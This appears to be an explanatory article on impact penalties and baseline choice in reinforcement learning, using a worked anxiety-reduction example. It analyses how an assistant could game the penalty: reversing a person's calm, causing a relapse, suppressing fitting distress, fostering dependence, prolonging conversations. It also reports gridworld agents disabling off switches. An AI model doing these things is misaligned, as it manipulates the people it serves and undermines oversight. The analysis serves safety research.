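# Offsetting and baseline choice when an AI's intended effect is a change in a person

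## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. An impact penalty reduces that reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a reference state, called the baseline. Researchers proposed the penalty to guard against side effects, which are changes that the agent causes but its task does not ask for. However, the intended effect, the change that the task does ask for, also moves the world away from the baseline. This problem is most serious when the task is to change a person. An assistant that calms a frightened user has had an impact on that user, and under some baselines it earns a higher reward if it then undoes the calming.

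### Why designers penalise impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and no list of such harms is likely to be complete. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption to them for a tiny gain on the task.

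In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out that an AI could achieve the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient and destroying all the cells in her body. A designer can forbid killing, imprisonment or loss of happiness, but a more powerful AI needs a longer list of prohibitions. Armstrong and Levinstein propose building an AI that has little effect on anything, so that the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden outcomes. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) illustrate its subject with the final condition in a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else".

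In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide the reward that a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task. Designers can usually foresee what matters for the task, but the environment part has to cover everything else that might happen, so mistakes are more likely there. A penalty on change is a coarse substitute for the environment part. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change will more often harm than help. Amodei and colleagues likewise expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

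The concern now extends to language-model agents, which act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) groups the side-effect penalties of reinforcement learning with current safety tests for these agents, because both address the worry that an agent may change the world in ways nobody asked for.

### The formula and its parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty the form that most later work uses. At every time step *t* the agent receives

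total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The state that follows is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the scaling factor β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier written a formula of the same form, U = u − μR. They gave the task term u an upper limit but left the penalty R without one, so no gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

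Without the penalty, the agent is again indifferent to the vase, and without the task reward, it has no reason to do anything useful. *RLVP* (2026) reports an example of the second problem, though it studies penalties for breaking rules rather than for impact. When agents were trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run because they settled into inaction, which broke no rules.

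Deviation measures differ in what they count. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as there is no way back, so breaking a hundred vases incurs no greater penalty than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to fix this. It measures how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Attainable utility generalises this by comparing how well the agent could do on a range of other goals from the current state and from the baseline. The designer must also decide whether to count only losses or changes in both directions.

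The size of a change does not determine whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI will prefer a reaction that releases a small amount of mostly toxic waste to one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. No value of β corrects this, since a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said it was probably impossible to construct an impact measure that is both useful and independent of what people value.

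β is also hard to set. If it is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used the highest value that still let their agent complete its current task. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a designer can safely find such a value for a powerful AI by starting high and gradually lowering it. The designer might lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and lead to dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which works with attainable utility, replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

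### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain how β should separate intended effects from side effects. In the vase example, an agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the omelette example, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, and an agent with no penalty would cause them. But the agent can still reach B by walking around the vase, which takes slightly longer, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Breaking the eggs therefore gains much more reward than breaking the vase, and β should make the penalty larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the gain from breaking the eggs.

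Suppose that breaking the vase adds g₁ to the task reward and D₁ to the total deviation over the task, and that breaking the eggs adds g₂ and D₂. The agent spares the vase if the penalty weight β is greater than g₁/D₁, and it makes the omelette if β is less than g₂/D₂. A β that does both exists only if breaking the eggs adds more reward per unit of deviation than breaking the vase. Under a strict rule against ever making the starting state unreachable, the agent cannot make the omelette, however large the reward.

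However, the formula does not distinguish intended effects from side effects. It penalizes breaking the eggs just as it would penalize breaking the vase, and the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for the objective, but the formula has no term for necessity. This does little harm with eggs, since the agent cannot put them back together. But if the agent can reverse an intended effect, and doing so lowers the penalty under the chosen baseline, it can collect the reward for the change and then undo it.

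### Three baselines

Naiff and Goel describe a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen. This point of comparison is the baseline, and there are three main candidates for it in the literature.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It is the simplest to compute, but Amodei and colleagues called the idea "very naive" because the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. This fault is called interference: the agent prevents changes it did not cause in order to lower the measured impact. Krakovna's example on AXRP is a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the sandwich is eaten, nobody can do anything else with it, so an agent that loses reward whenever options disappear has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues later proposed a test for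 interference, in which the task reward is set to zero so that only the impact term remains. If any course of action then scores higher than following the default from the start, the impact term gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sandwich in that world too, so the agent no longer gains by stopping the meal. Armstrong and Levinstein take "doing nothing" to mean that nobody ever successfully turned the AI on, while Krakovna and colleagues take it to mean that the agent takes a null action at every step, which has the same effect as being off for that step.

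The inaction baseline has its own fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes an effect of its actions to lower the measured impact. In one of the gridworlds (small simulated grids) that Krakovna and colleagues built, the agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Lindner and colleagues attribute offsetting to designers who reward completing a task but seldom separately reward each of the consequences that made it worth doing. Those consequences then have a reward of zero, so only the penalty applies to them. Naiff and Goel note that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when a robot closes a door that it opened on its way to fetch groceries.

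The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The comparison restarts at each step from the state the agent was just in. The agent is therefore penalized once for each change, at the step that causes it, and undoing the change later does not cancel that penalty. However, the designer has to add a forecast to catch delayed effects.

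Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its environment nor itself. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what happens by default, even if the default is bad, because the agent did not cause the bad outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which surveys several kinds of reference value, reads the side-effects literature much as Krakovna and colleagues do, treating the baseline there as a reference for measuring impact and not as a standard of performance. A default baseline is awkward when someone needs help, because the state in which they go without it counts as zero impact.

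### Why a person is a harder case

In the room with the box, the robot can move one object without disturbing the one it should protect. When the task is to calm someone, the thing to change and the thing to protect are the same mind, and reducing the person's anxiety may also change their caution, memories and commitments. The assumption that the present state already suits people holds only in part, since the person wants help because some of that state does not suit them. Much of what follows from success is also part of the purpose. A calmer person may sleep better or accept an invitation, and a broad deviation measure would count all of these effects. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that such good downstream effects are difficult to specify in full and hard to disentangle from side effects. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes where a crude penalty could lead.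 In one example, an AI that has cured cancer takes offsetting actions to keep the annual death statistics constant. In another, an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it taken the null action. The second example matters most here because the AI lowers its measured impact by altering people. An assistant whose task is to change someone's state of mind can do this from the outset, and it can reverse the person's calm, whereas a robot cannot restore a broken egg.

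### The anxiety case

The following small example uses invented numbers to compare the baselines directly. An assistant must lower a person's anxiety score from 8 to 3, where a higher score means more anxiety. It has 20 steps, the length of an episode in the conveyor-belt test, and it earns a task reward for getting the score to 3. If the assistant does nothing, the score stays at 8. The penalty at each step is the absolute gap between the actual score and the baseline score, and β = 1, so a one-point gap reduces the reward by one unit at each step where it occurs.

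The set-up's simplifications affect the results. The score would stay at 8 without the assistant, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, and there is no natural recovery or decline for the assistant to interfere with. Using the absolute gap penalizes a fall in anxiety as much as a rise of the same size. The deviation measure depends only on the score, so teaching the person to breathe slowly and persuading them to ignore a real danger have the same measured impact if both bring the score to 3 at the same pace.

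## Comparing with a world in which the AI never acted

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that side-effects researchers often use the inaction baseline. This baseline handles outside changes and lasting harm well, but it can give an assistant a reason to undo its own success. After calming a person, the assistant can get more reward by making them anxious again.

### Outside changes and lasting harm

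Suppose the person gets a worrying phone call at step 5, which would raise their anxiety from 8 to 9 with or without the assistant. The inaction baseline also rises to 9, so an assistant measured against it loses nothing. The starting-state baseline stays at 8, so an assistant measured against it would lose one unit at each of the remaining 16 steps if it did nothing, and would gain by blocking the call.

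Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of interference in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The task reward therefore gives it no reason to touch the dish. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Every penalty scored close to 1 with both the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 because the agent removed the dish. Unreachability did not cause interference with that baseline, but only because it had no influence on the agent. Nothing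 the agent did could make the starting state reachable again, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the dish once per episode. When they added one, so that the agent got no credit for tasks that would have become impossible if it had done nothing, interference fell to zero. With a neural-network approximation built to scale up the method, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

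Krakovna and colleagues also proved that this baseline removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic environment, meaning one without chance events. The proof uses an imaginary reference agent that starts from the do-nothing state. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so it can never earn more credit than it would by doing nothing. Chance events complicate this. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, they want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on this particular visit, but they say it is unclear how to do that outside a simulation. The same difficulty arises in working out what would have happened to an anxious person if the AI had done nothing.

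The inaction baseline also keeps penalising lasting harm. Suppose that a careless remark by the assistant at step 5 raises the person's score from 8 to 10. The baseline is still 8, so the assistant loses two units at every step until it repairs the damage, or 32 units in total if it never does. If the baseline restarted at each step, the harm would soon become part of it. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, so that an agent that opens a door still has a reason to close it.

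"Never acting" is harder to define when an AI affects a person than when it affects a vase. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, so a world without the agent differs from one in which the agent is present but idle. Someone who writes to an assistant and gets no reply may end up more anxious than someone who had no assistant and phoned a friend. Lindner and colleagues also warn that inaction from the start can be dangerous when an agent takes over from a human, as when it takes the wheel of a moving car. Similarly, if an assistant takes over a crisis call from a counsellor, the inaction baseline is a world in which nobody answers the caller.

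### Why the assistant gains by undoing its success

Let the designer pay an event reward of 50, once, when the score first reaches 3. Suppose also that the assistant can lower the score from 8 to 3 in one step and raise it again just as quickly. With β = 1, three courses of action give these totals:

- Calm the person and keep them calm: 50 − (20 × 5) = 50 − 100 = −50.
- Calm the person at step 1 and restore the anxiety by step 2: 50 − 5 = 45.
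- Do nothing: 0.

The assistant receives less reward if it calms the person and the change lasts than if it does nothing, and it receives the most if the change is later reversed. It keeps the reward of 50 whatever happens afterwards, but the penalty continues for as long as the person is calmer than they would have been if it had never acted.

Changing the reward or β does not make the assistant keep the person calm. With an event reward E, a gap of d points and n steps, keeping the change earns E − βdn, and undoing it after one step earns E − βd. The difference is βd(n − 1), or 95 in this case, which does not depend on E. If the reward is raised to 200, keeping the person calm earns 100 and undoing the calm earns 195. If β is lowered to 0.1 instead, the totals are 40 and 49.5. If β is above 10, the penalty for even one calm step exceeds the reward, so the assistant does nothing. No positive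 β makes lasting calm the best course, although a suitable β can solve the vase and omelette examples.

The sums assume no penalty for undoing. Such a penalty would deter the assistant only if it exceeded 95, and that threshold rises with the length of the episode. The assistant can also earn 45 by leaving the person anxious for 19 steps and calming them at the last step. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, the assistant does better by calming the person early and then undoing it.

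The same arithmetic gives a worse result when the task is to prevent a relapse. Suppose the person has recovered to a score of 3 and would relapse to 8 at step 1 without help. The designer gives the assistant a reward of 50 once it has averted the relapse. If the assistant had never acted, the person would be at 8, so keeping them well for 20 steps earns a net −50. Averting the relapse and then causing it by step 2 earns 45, and letting it happen earns 0. The assistant therefore does best by causing the relapse it was just rewarded for preventing. The starting-state baseline gives the right answer here because the person began at 3, so keeping them there incurs no penalty and the assistant earns the full 50.

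Naiff and Goel observe that the inaction baseline requires an agent to reverse its past actions as far as possible, even those it took before it reasoned about impact, and regardless of the harm this may do. They add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. If an AI made someone calmer a year ago, that person may since have taken a demanding job, and reversing the change would leave them doing that job with their old anxiety.

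### The conveyor-belt experiment

In the conveyor-belt gridworld where Krakovna and colleagues observed offsetting, each episode runs for 20 steps. The agent earns 50 when it removes the vase from the belt, and moving around costs it nothing. As in the relapse task, the agent's job is to prevent something that would otherwise happen.

The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects them through trial and error. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. It had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 0 means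 that none of the eight values did better, as the arithmetic of the anxiety case would predict.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so it almost always left the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, several penalties brought the score down to 0 because the agent put the vase back on the belt. The results depended on whether the deviation measure was discounted, which means it accounts for how many steps the agent needs to reach a state, or undiscounted, which means it considers only whether the agent can reach it. They also depended on whether the measure was decrease-only, counting just lost options, or absolute, counting gained options as well.

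| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Vase safe | Vase put back | Vase safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Vase safe | Vase safe | Vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decrease-only | Vase safe | Vase put back | Vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Vase safe | Vase put back | Vase safe |
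| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decrease-only | Vase safe | Vase safe | Vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Vase safe | Vase put back | Vase safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decrease-only | Vase safe | Mixed | Vase safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Vase safe | Vase put back | Vase safe |

Krakovna and colleagues think the mixed result probably reflects a failure of the learning process to converge.

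The starting-state baseline did well with the vase because the vase was intact at the start, so saving it kept the world close to the baseline. But an anxious person starts with anxiety at 8, so calming them moves the world away from both the starting state and the do-nothing world. The starting-state baseline would therefore reward undoing the calm too.

The agent had nothing to offset under the two undiscounted measures that kept the vase safe. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent loses no options and incurs no penalty. But with discounting, the agent does incur a penalty, because the vase ends up broken in the do-nothing world, whereas an agent that has saved it would need several steps to reach any state with a broken vase. A discounted measure counts those extra steps as a loss, which the agent can remove by letting the vase break. The absolute measures also penalize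 improvement, because an intact vase leaves open some states that a broken one rules out.

A designer could try to avoid offsetting in the anxiety case by choosing an undiscounted, decrease-only measure. Calming the person would then incur no penalty if the assistant could always make them anxious again, but neither would any other reversible change. The assistant could frighten the person or make them dependent on it without penalty, as long as the change could be reversed. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise inaction baseline.

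They also tested whether the agent would disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. With undiscounted unreachability, the agent left both the switch and the vase alone, but in another gridworld it pushed a box into a corner from which the box could not be recovered. None of the measures they paired with the inaction baseline succeeded in all four gridworlds.

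Later work has often used the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before it acts. The paper treats the inaction baseline as more reasonable than the starting state but adopts the stepwise baseline.

### Paying for the calm state

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (2020) proposes to fix the problem by changing the task reward and keeping the inaction baseline. The designer replaces the event reward with a state reward, which the agent receives at every step while the task remains complete. In the vase world, the agent could receive 1 for every state in which the vase is intact and 0 for every other state. The agent can still undo its side effects, but it loses reward if it undoes the intended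 effect. She thinks this is reasonable to ask of the designer, because saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the agent should do.

Krakovna and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix to the future-tasks paper. Their method runs its baseline from the start of the episode, so it too gives an agent with an event reward a reason to put the vase back on the belt. They propose the state reward as one possible way to remove that reason, but they did not test this because their experiments did not include the conveyor-belt vase task.

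In the anxiety case, if the designer gives a reward of 6 for every step at which the score is 3, each calm step yields a net gain of 1 after the penalty of 5. Keeping the person calm for 20 steps yields 120 − 100 = 20, while undoing the calm after one step yields 6 − 5 = 1. Waiting until the last step is no longer an advantage either.

| Course of action | Event reward of 50 | State reward of 6 per calm step |
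|---|---|---|
| Calm the person and keep them calm | −50 | 20 |
| Calm the person, then restore the anxiety by step 2 | 45 | 1 |
| Leave the person anxious until the last step, then calm them | 45 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The repair works only if the reward per step is greater than the penalty per step. With a reward of 4 per calm step, keeping the person calm earns 80 − 100 = −20 and undoing the calm earns −1, so the assistant does best by doing nothing. Vika writes that the state reward would remove the incentive to offset in the vase world. A summary of her post for the Alignment Newsletter, in the comments, says only that the incentive becomes weaker.

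The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the measured effect of success will be, and with a person this effect can grow. Suppose the deviation measure covers more than the anxiety score. After ten calm steps the person is sleeping better and seeing friends, and the gap rises from 5 to 8. The assistant now gains 1 at each of the first ten steps and loses 2 at each of the last ten, so keeping the change gives a total of −10. If it restores the original state after step 10, it finishes with 10. The state reward outweighs the penalty for the calm itself but not the added penalty for the good effects that follow, so the assistant again has an incentive to undo the calm.

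For designers who cannot write a suitable state reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the anxiety case, the event reward of 50 arrives at step 1, and the new baseline is a calm person with whom the assistant does nothing further. If that person would stay calm, keeping them at 3 earns 50 − 5 = 45. Restoring the anxiety now subtracts 5 at each of the other 19 steps, for a total of −50, which reverses the original result. The method assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer gives none for partial progress. The new baseline also includes whatever the assistant did before the reward, such as any false reassurance, so Vika adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch delayed effects. If the person would drift back to 8 without further support, the new baseline also returns to 8, and the assistant again loses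 reward by keeping them calm.

In either form of the inaction baseline, the baseline state depends on how much time has passed since the comparison began. The agent cannot work it out from its previous state alone, which makes standard learning methods harder to apply. To avoid this, Vika suggests either drawing a single baseline state at random from the forecast of doing nothing, or computing one penalty at the start by comparing that forecast with a forecast of the agent's whole course of action. She thinks the inaction baseline can satisfy all of her criteria with one of these changes and a well-specified task reward.

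### Holding a person in the rewarded state

Lindner and colleagues doubt that the state reward is a satisfactory solution, because a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the rewarded states and ignore their side effects. Their objection is about agents in general. Its application to changes in a person is inferred from the worked case, and no experiment supports it.

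Suppose that the assistant has brought the score to 3 and that after step 10 the person learns that a close friend is gravely ill. Distress would be fitting. Suppose also that the score would return to 8 for the last ten steps if the assistant stood back, and would be 8 in those steps if it had never acted. An assistant that lets the distress come earns nothing more and finishes with 10. If it instead holds the person at 3, by distracting them or telling them that the friend will be fine, it gains another unit at every step and finishes with 20. If it could foresee the news, it would also gain by keeping it from them. The penalty depends only on the score, so it does not discourage any of these methods in particular.

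The strength of this incentive depends on how far the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step, and the same margin keeps the assistant from undoing the calm. A designer who wants to protect later good effects, such as better sleep, might raise the reward from 6 to 10 per step. The assistant would then gain 5 per step by suppressing the distress. If worse news about the illness would have pushed the do-nothing score to 10, holding the person at 3 would incur a penalty of 7 per step. The assistant would then let the distress come at a reward of 6, but at a reward of 10 it would still gain 3 per step by preventing it. Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on whether the distress is fitting.

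Lindner and colleagues add that a state reward gives an agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, because the agent keeps receiving reward after the task is complete. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to shutdown may be the person ending the conversation. If the designer measures the score only during the conversation, the assistant loses ten units of reward when a person leaves after step 10, so it benefits from keeping them talking. Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no distinct goal state. An anxiety score provides one, but consoling a bereaved person has no obvious point at which the task is complete and the reward should begin.

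A defender of the state reward can reply that the designer could give the reward of 6 per calm step only while nothing has happened that makes distress fitting. After the news about the friend, holding the person at 3 would then bring a penalty of 5 per step and no reward, so the assistant would stop. This removes the incentive to suppress distress, but the penalty is still measured from a baseline of 8. If the person's own distress would settle at 6, the assistant would be penalized 2 per step for leaving them there and could avoid the penalty by upsetting them further. The designer would also have to suspend the penalty on the anxiety score and specify in advance which events justify distress.

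A time limit has a similar problem. If the state reward stops after step 10 and the penalty continues, keeping the person calm throughout earns 60 − 100 = −40. Restoring the anxiety as soon as the reward stops earns 60 − 50 = 10, so the limit has only postponed the offsetting. If the designer ends the reward and the penalty on the score together, the assistant finishes with 10 whatever happens to the score afterwards, so it gains nothing by keeping the person calm or making them anxious again.

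## Comparing with doing nothing at each step

A designer can also leave the task reward as it is and change the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. Once the person is calm, their calm is part of the reference state, and the assistant gains nothing by undoing it. But any harm the assistant has already set in motion becomes part of it too, so the baseline gives the assistant no reason to correct that harm.

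### One penalty for each change

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline to prevent offsetting, which it does by giving the agent the penalty for a change at the same time as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it for the same reason.

With an event reward of 50 and β = 1, the anxiety case gives these totals:

- Calm the person and keep them calm: 50 − 5 = 45.
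- Calm the person at step 1 and restore the anxiety at step 2: 50 − 5 − 5 = 40.
- Do nothing: 0.

At step 1 the assistant loses 5 because the score is 3 and would otherwise have been 8. At step 2 the score would stay at 3 without any action, so leaving it there brings no penalty, and raising it to 8 loses another 5. For an event reward E and a gap of d points, keeping the change earns E − βd and undoing it earns E − 2βd. The length of the episode no longer matters, and lasting calm earns more than both alternatives for any β between 0 and 10, whereas no positive β gave that result under the inaction baseline.

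This baseline also gives the right result in the relapse task. If one intervention at step 1 prevents the relapse for good, the assistant earns 45 for preventing it, but 40 if it then causes the relapse itself. As under the inaction baseline, the assistant loses nothing by letting the worrying phone call through.

These sums assume that the calm lasts without further help. Suppose instead that the score would jump back to 8 at any step where the assistant withheld support. Each step of support would then open a new gap of 5, and the penalties over 20 steps would total 100, as they do under the inaction baseline. The assistant would have no reason to make the person anxious, but it would do best to collect the reward at step 1, keep its 45 and stop helping, letting the person relapse.

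Turner and colleagues tested the baseline with attainable utility. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on a further goal i if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The researchers drew 30 such goals at random and ran their agents in five gridworlds, including a version of the conveyor-belt vase task. A hidden performance score added 1 if the agent completed the task and subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect that the gridworld was built to detect. With the stepwise baseline, an agent that planned ahead achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. When the researchers changed only the baseline, to inaction, the agent put the vase back on the belt. When they changed it to the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet on its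 way to a human, and in another gridworld it disabled its off switch.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Under the starting-state baseline, the world is assumed to be well arranged when the agent begins. Under the inaction baseline, processes already under way are assumed to arrange it well. Under the stepwise baseline, these processes are assumed to keep rearranging the world in response to the agent. The stepwise baseline is meant partly to allow for people's responses, such as taking a demanding job after an AI has made them calmer. If the AI restored that person's old anxiety a year later, it would incur a new penalty under the stepwise baseline but be rewarded under the inaction baseline.

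### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Under the stepwise baseline, harm becomes part of the reference state just as calm does. Consider the careless remark that raised the person's score from 8 to 10. Under the inaction baseline, the assistant's penalty for the remark is 32 units if it never repairs the damage. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 2 units at step 5 and nothing afterwards. Repairing the damage would add another 2 units, so the assistant gets a lower penalty by leaving the person at 10.

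The simplest form of the stepwise penalty misses some harm. Krakovna describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is in the air and intact. When it reaches the ground, it breaks even if the agent does nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

Turner and colleagues show that a one-step comparison can miss a large effect. In their example, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. One of the further goals gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the agent is still on, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. With their γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 on this goal. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of only 1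 for an action that decides whether it stays on or shuts down.

The remedy is to compare two forecasts, called inaction rollouts. In the first, the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and in the second, it does nothing at that step either. The dropped vase breaks only in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, which is easy to compute but ignores anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the state k steps ahead. Applied to a score, this average gives a penalty of 5 for a lasting five-point change that begins at once, and a penalty of 4γ⁵, or about 3.8 if γ is 0.99, for a lasting four-point change that begins five steps later.

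### The door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for a delayed effect in advance, and preventing the effect later does not remove the penalty. In the first of Vika's two examples, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the default is that it stays open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version in which the wind may then blow in and knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent incurs that penalty even if it then closes the door and saves the vase.

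In the second example, an agent is rewarded for driving a car to the end of a straight road. Once the agent accelerates, the car travels at a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Ahead of it, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, and the agent incurs the penalty for this. One step later, the car will run the light if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no further penalty, and braking would probably incur a penalty of its own. The inaction baseline still refers to a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

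Braking offsets the acceleration just as making the person anxious again offsets calming them. Vika argues that offsetting is harmful when it undoes something the task was meant to achieve, and useful when it undoes something the agent did only on the way to that goal. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds. Lindner and colleagues find it unsatisfactory that existing baselines either rule out all offsetting or allow all of it, and they call for one that distinguishes harmful from useful offsetting.

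Stuart Armstrong commented on Vika's post that the penalty also needs to distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that has flown off the road. Vika answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight.

### When the person comes to depend on the help

The red-light problem can arise whenever an assistant starts something that continues without it. Suppose the assistant calms the person by scheduling reassuring messages that go out automatically, and the person comes to rely on them. Their dependence, measured on a separate scale, is 0 for the first five steps. Unless the assistant tapers the messages off at step 5, dependence rises to 4 at step 6 and stays there. The person stays calm either way. The penalty adds the gap in dependence to the gap in anxiety, and the rollouts compare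 the two forecasts at a single point ten steps ahead.

In the step 1 forecasts, the person is 5 points less anxious and 4 points more dependent with the messages than without them, so the assistant loses 9 points whether or not it later tapers the messages. By step 5, the forecast for doing nothing already includes the dependence. Tapering changes that forecast by 4 points, so the assistant loses another 4. It earns 50 − 9 = 41 if it leaves the messages running and 50 − 9 − 4 = 37 if it tapers them. Without rollouts it would earn 45 either way, because no action changes the dependence in the same step that the assistant takes it.

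A state reward doesn't change this. At 6 per calm step, the totals with rollouts are 120 − 9 = 111 without tapering and 120 − 13 = 107 with it, so tapering still scores 4 lower.

The inaction baseline handles the dependence correctly. If the assistant had never acted, dependence would be 0 throughout, so failing to taper incurs a penalty of 4 × 15 = 60 over steps 6 to 20. With a state reward of 6, the calm itself contributes a net 20, so the total is 20 with tapering and −40 without it.

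| Course of action | Stepwise, no rollouts, event reward of 50 | Stepwise with rollouts, event reward of 50 | Inaction baseline, state reward of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm the person and taper the messages at step 5 | 45 | 37 | 20 |
| Calm the person and leave the messages running | 45 | 41 | −40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rollouts do help the assistant choose a good method at the start. If it could calm the person just as well by teaching a breathing exercise that creates no dependence, it would earn 45 instead of 41. It would also earn 45 by scheduling the messages from the start to end at step 5, since the forecast would then contain no dependence. The stepwise baseline fails when the correction has to be a separate, later decision. This is probably common with people, because an assistant can seldom tell in advance when someone will be ready to do without its help. Studies of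 real users are needed to find out how often such dependence occurs.

The example also assumes that the deviation measure includes the person's dependence. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks could learn and preserve care for others, points out that attainable utility and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. Dependence takes options away from the person but may take none from the assistant. Turner similarly conceded, in the discussion of Vika's post, that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never show up in a measure of what the agent can achieve.

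### What doing nothing means in mid-action

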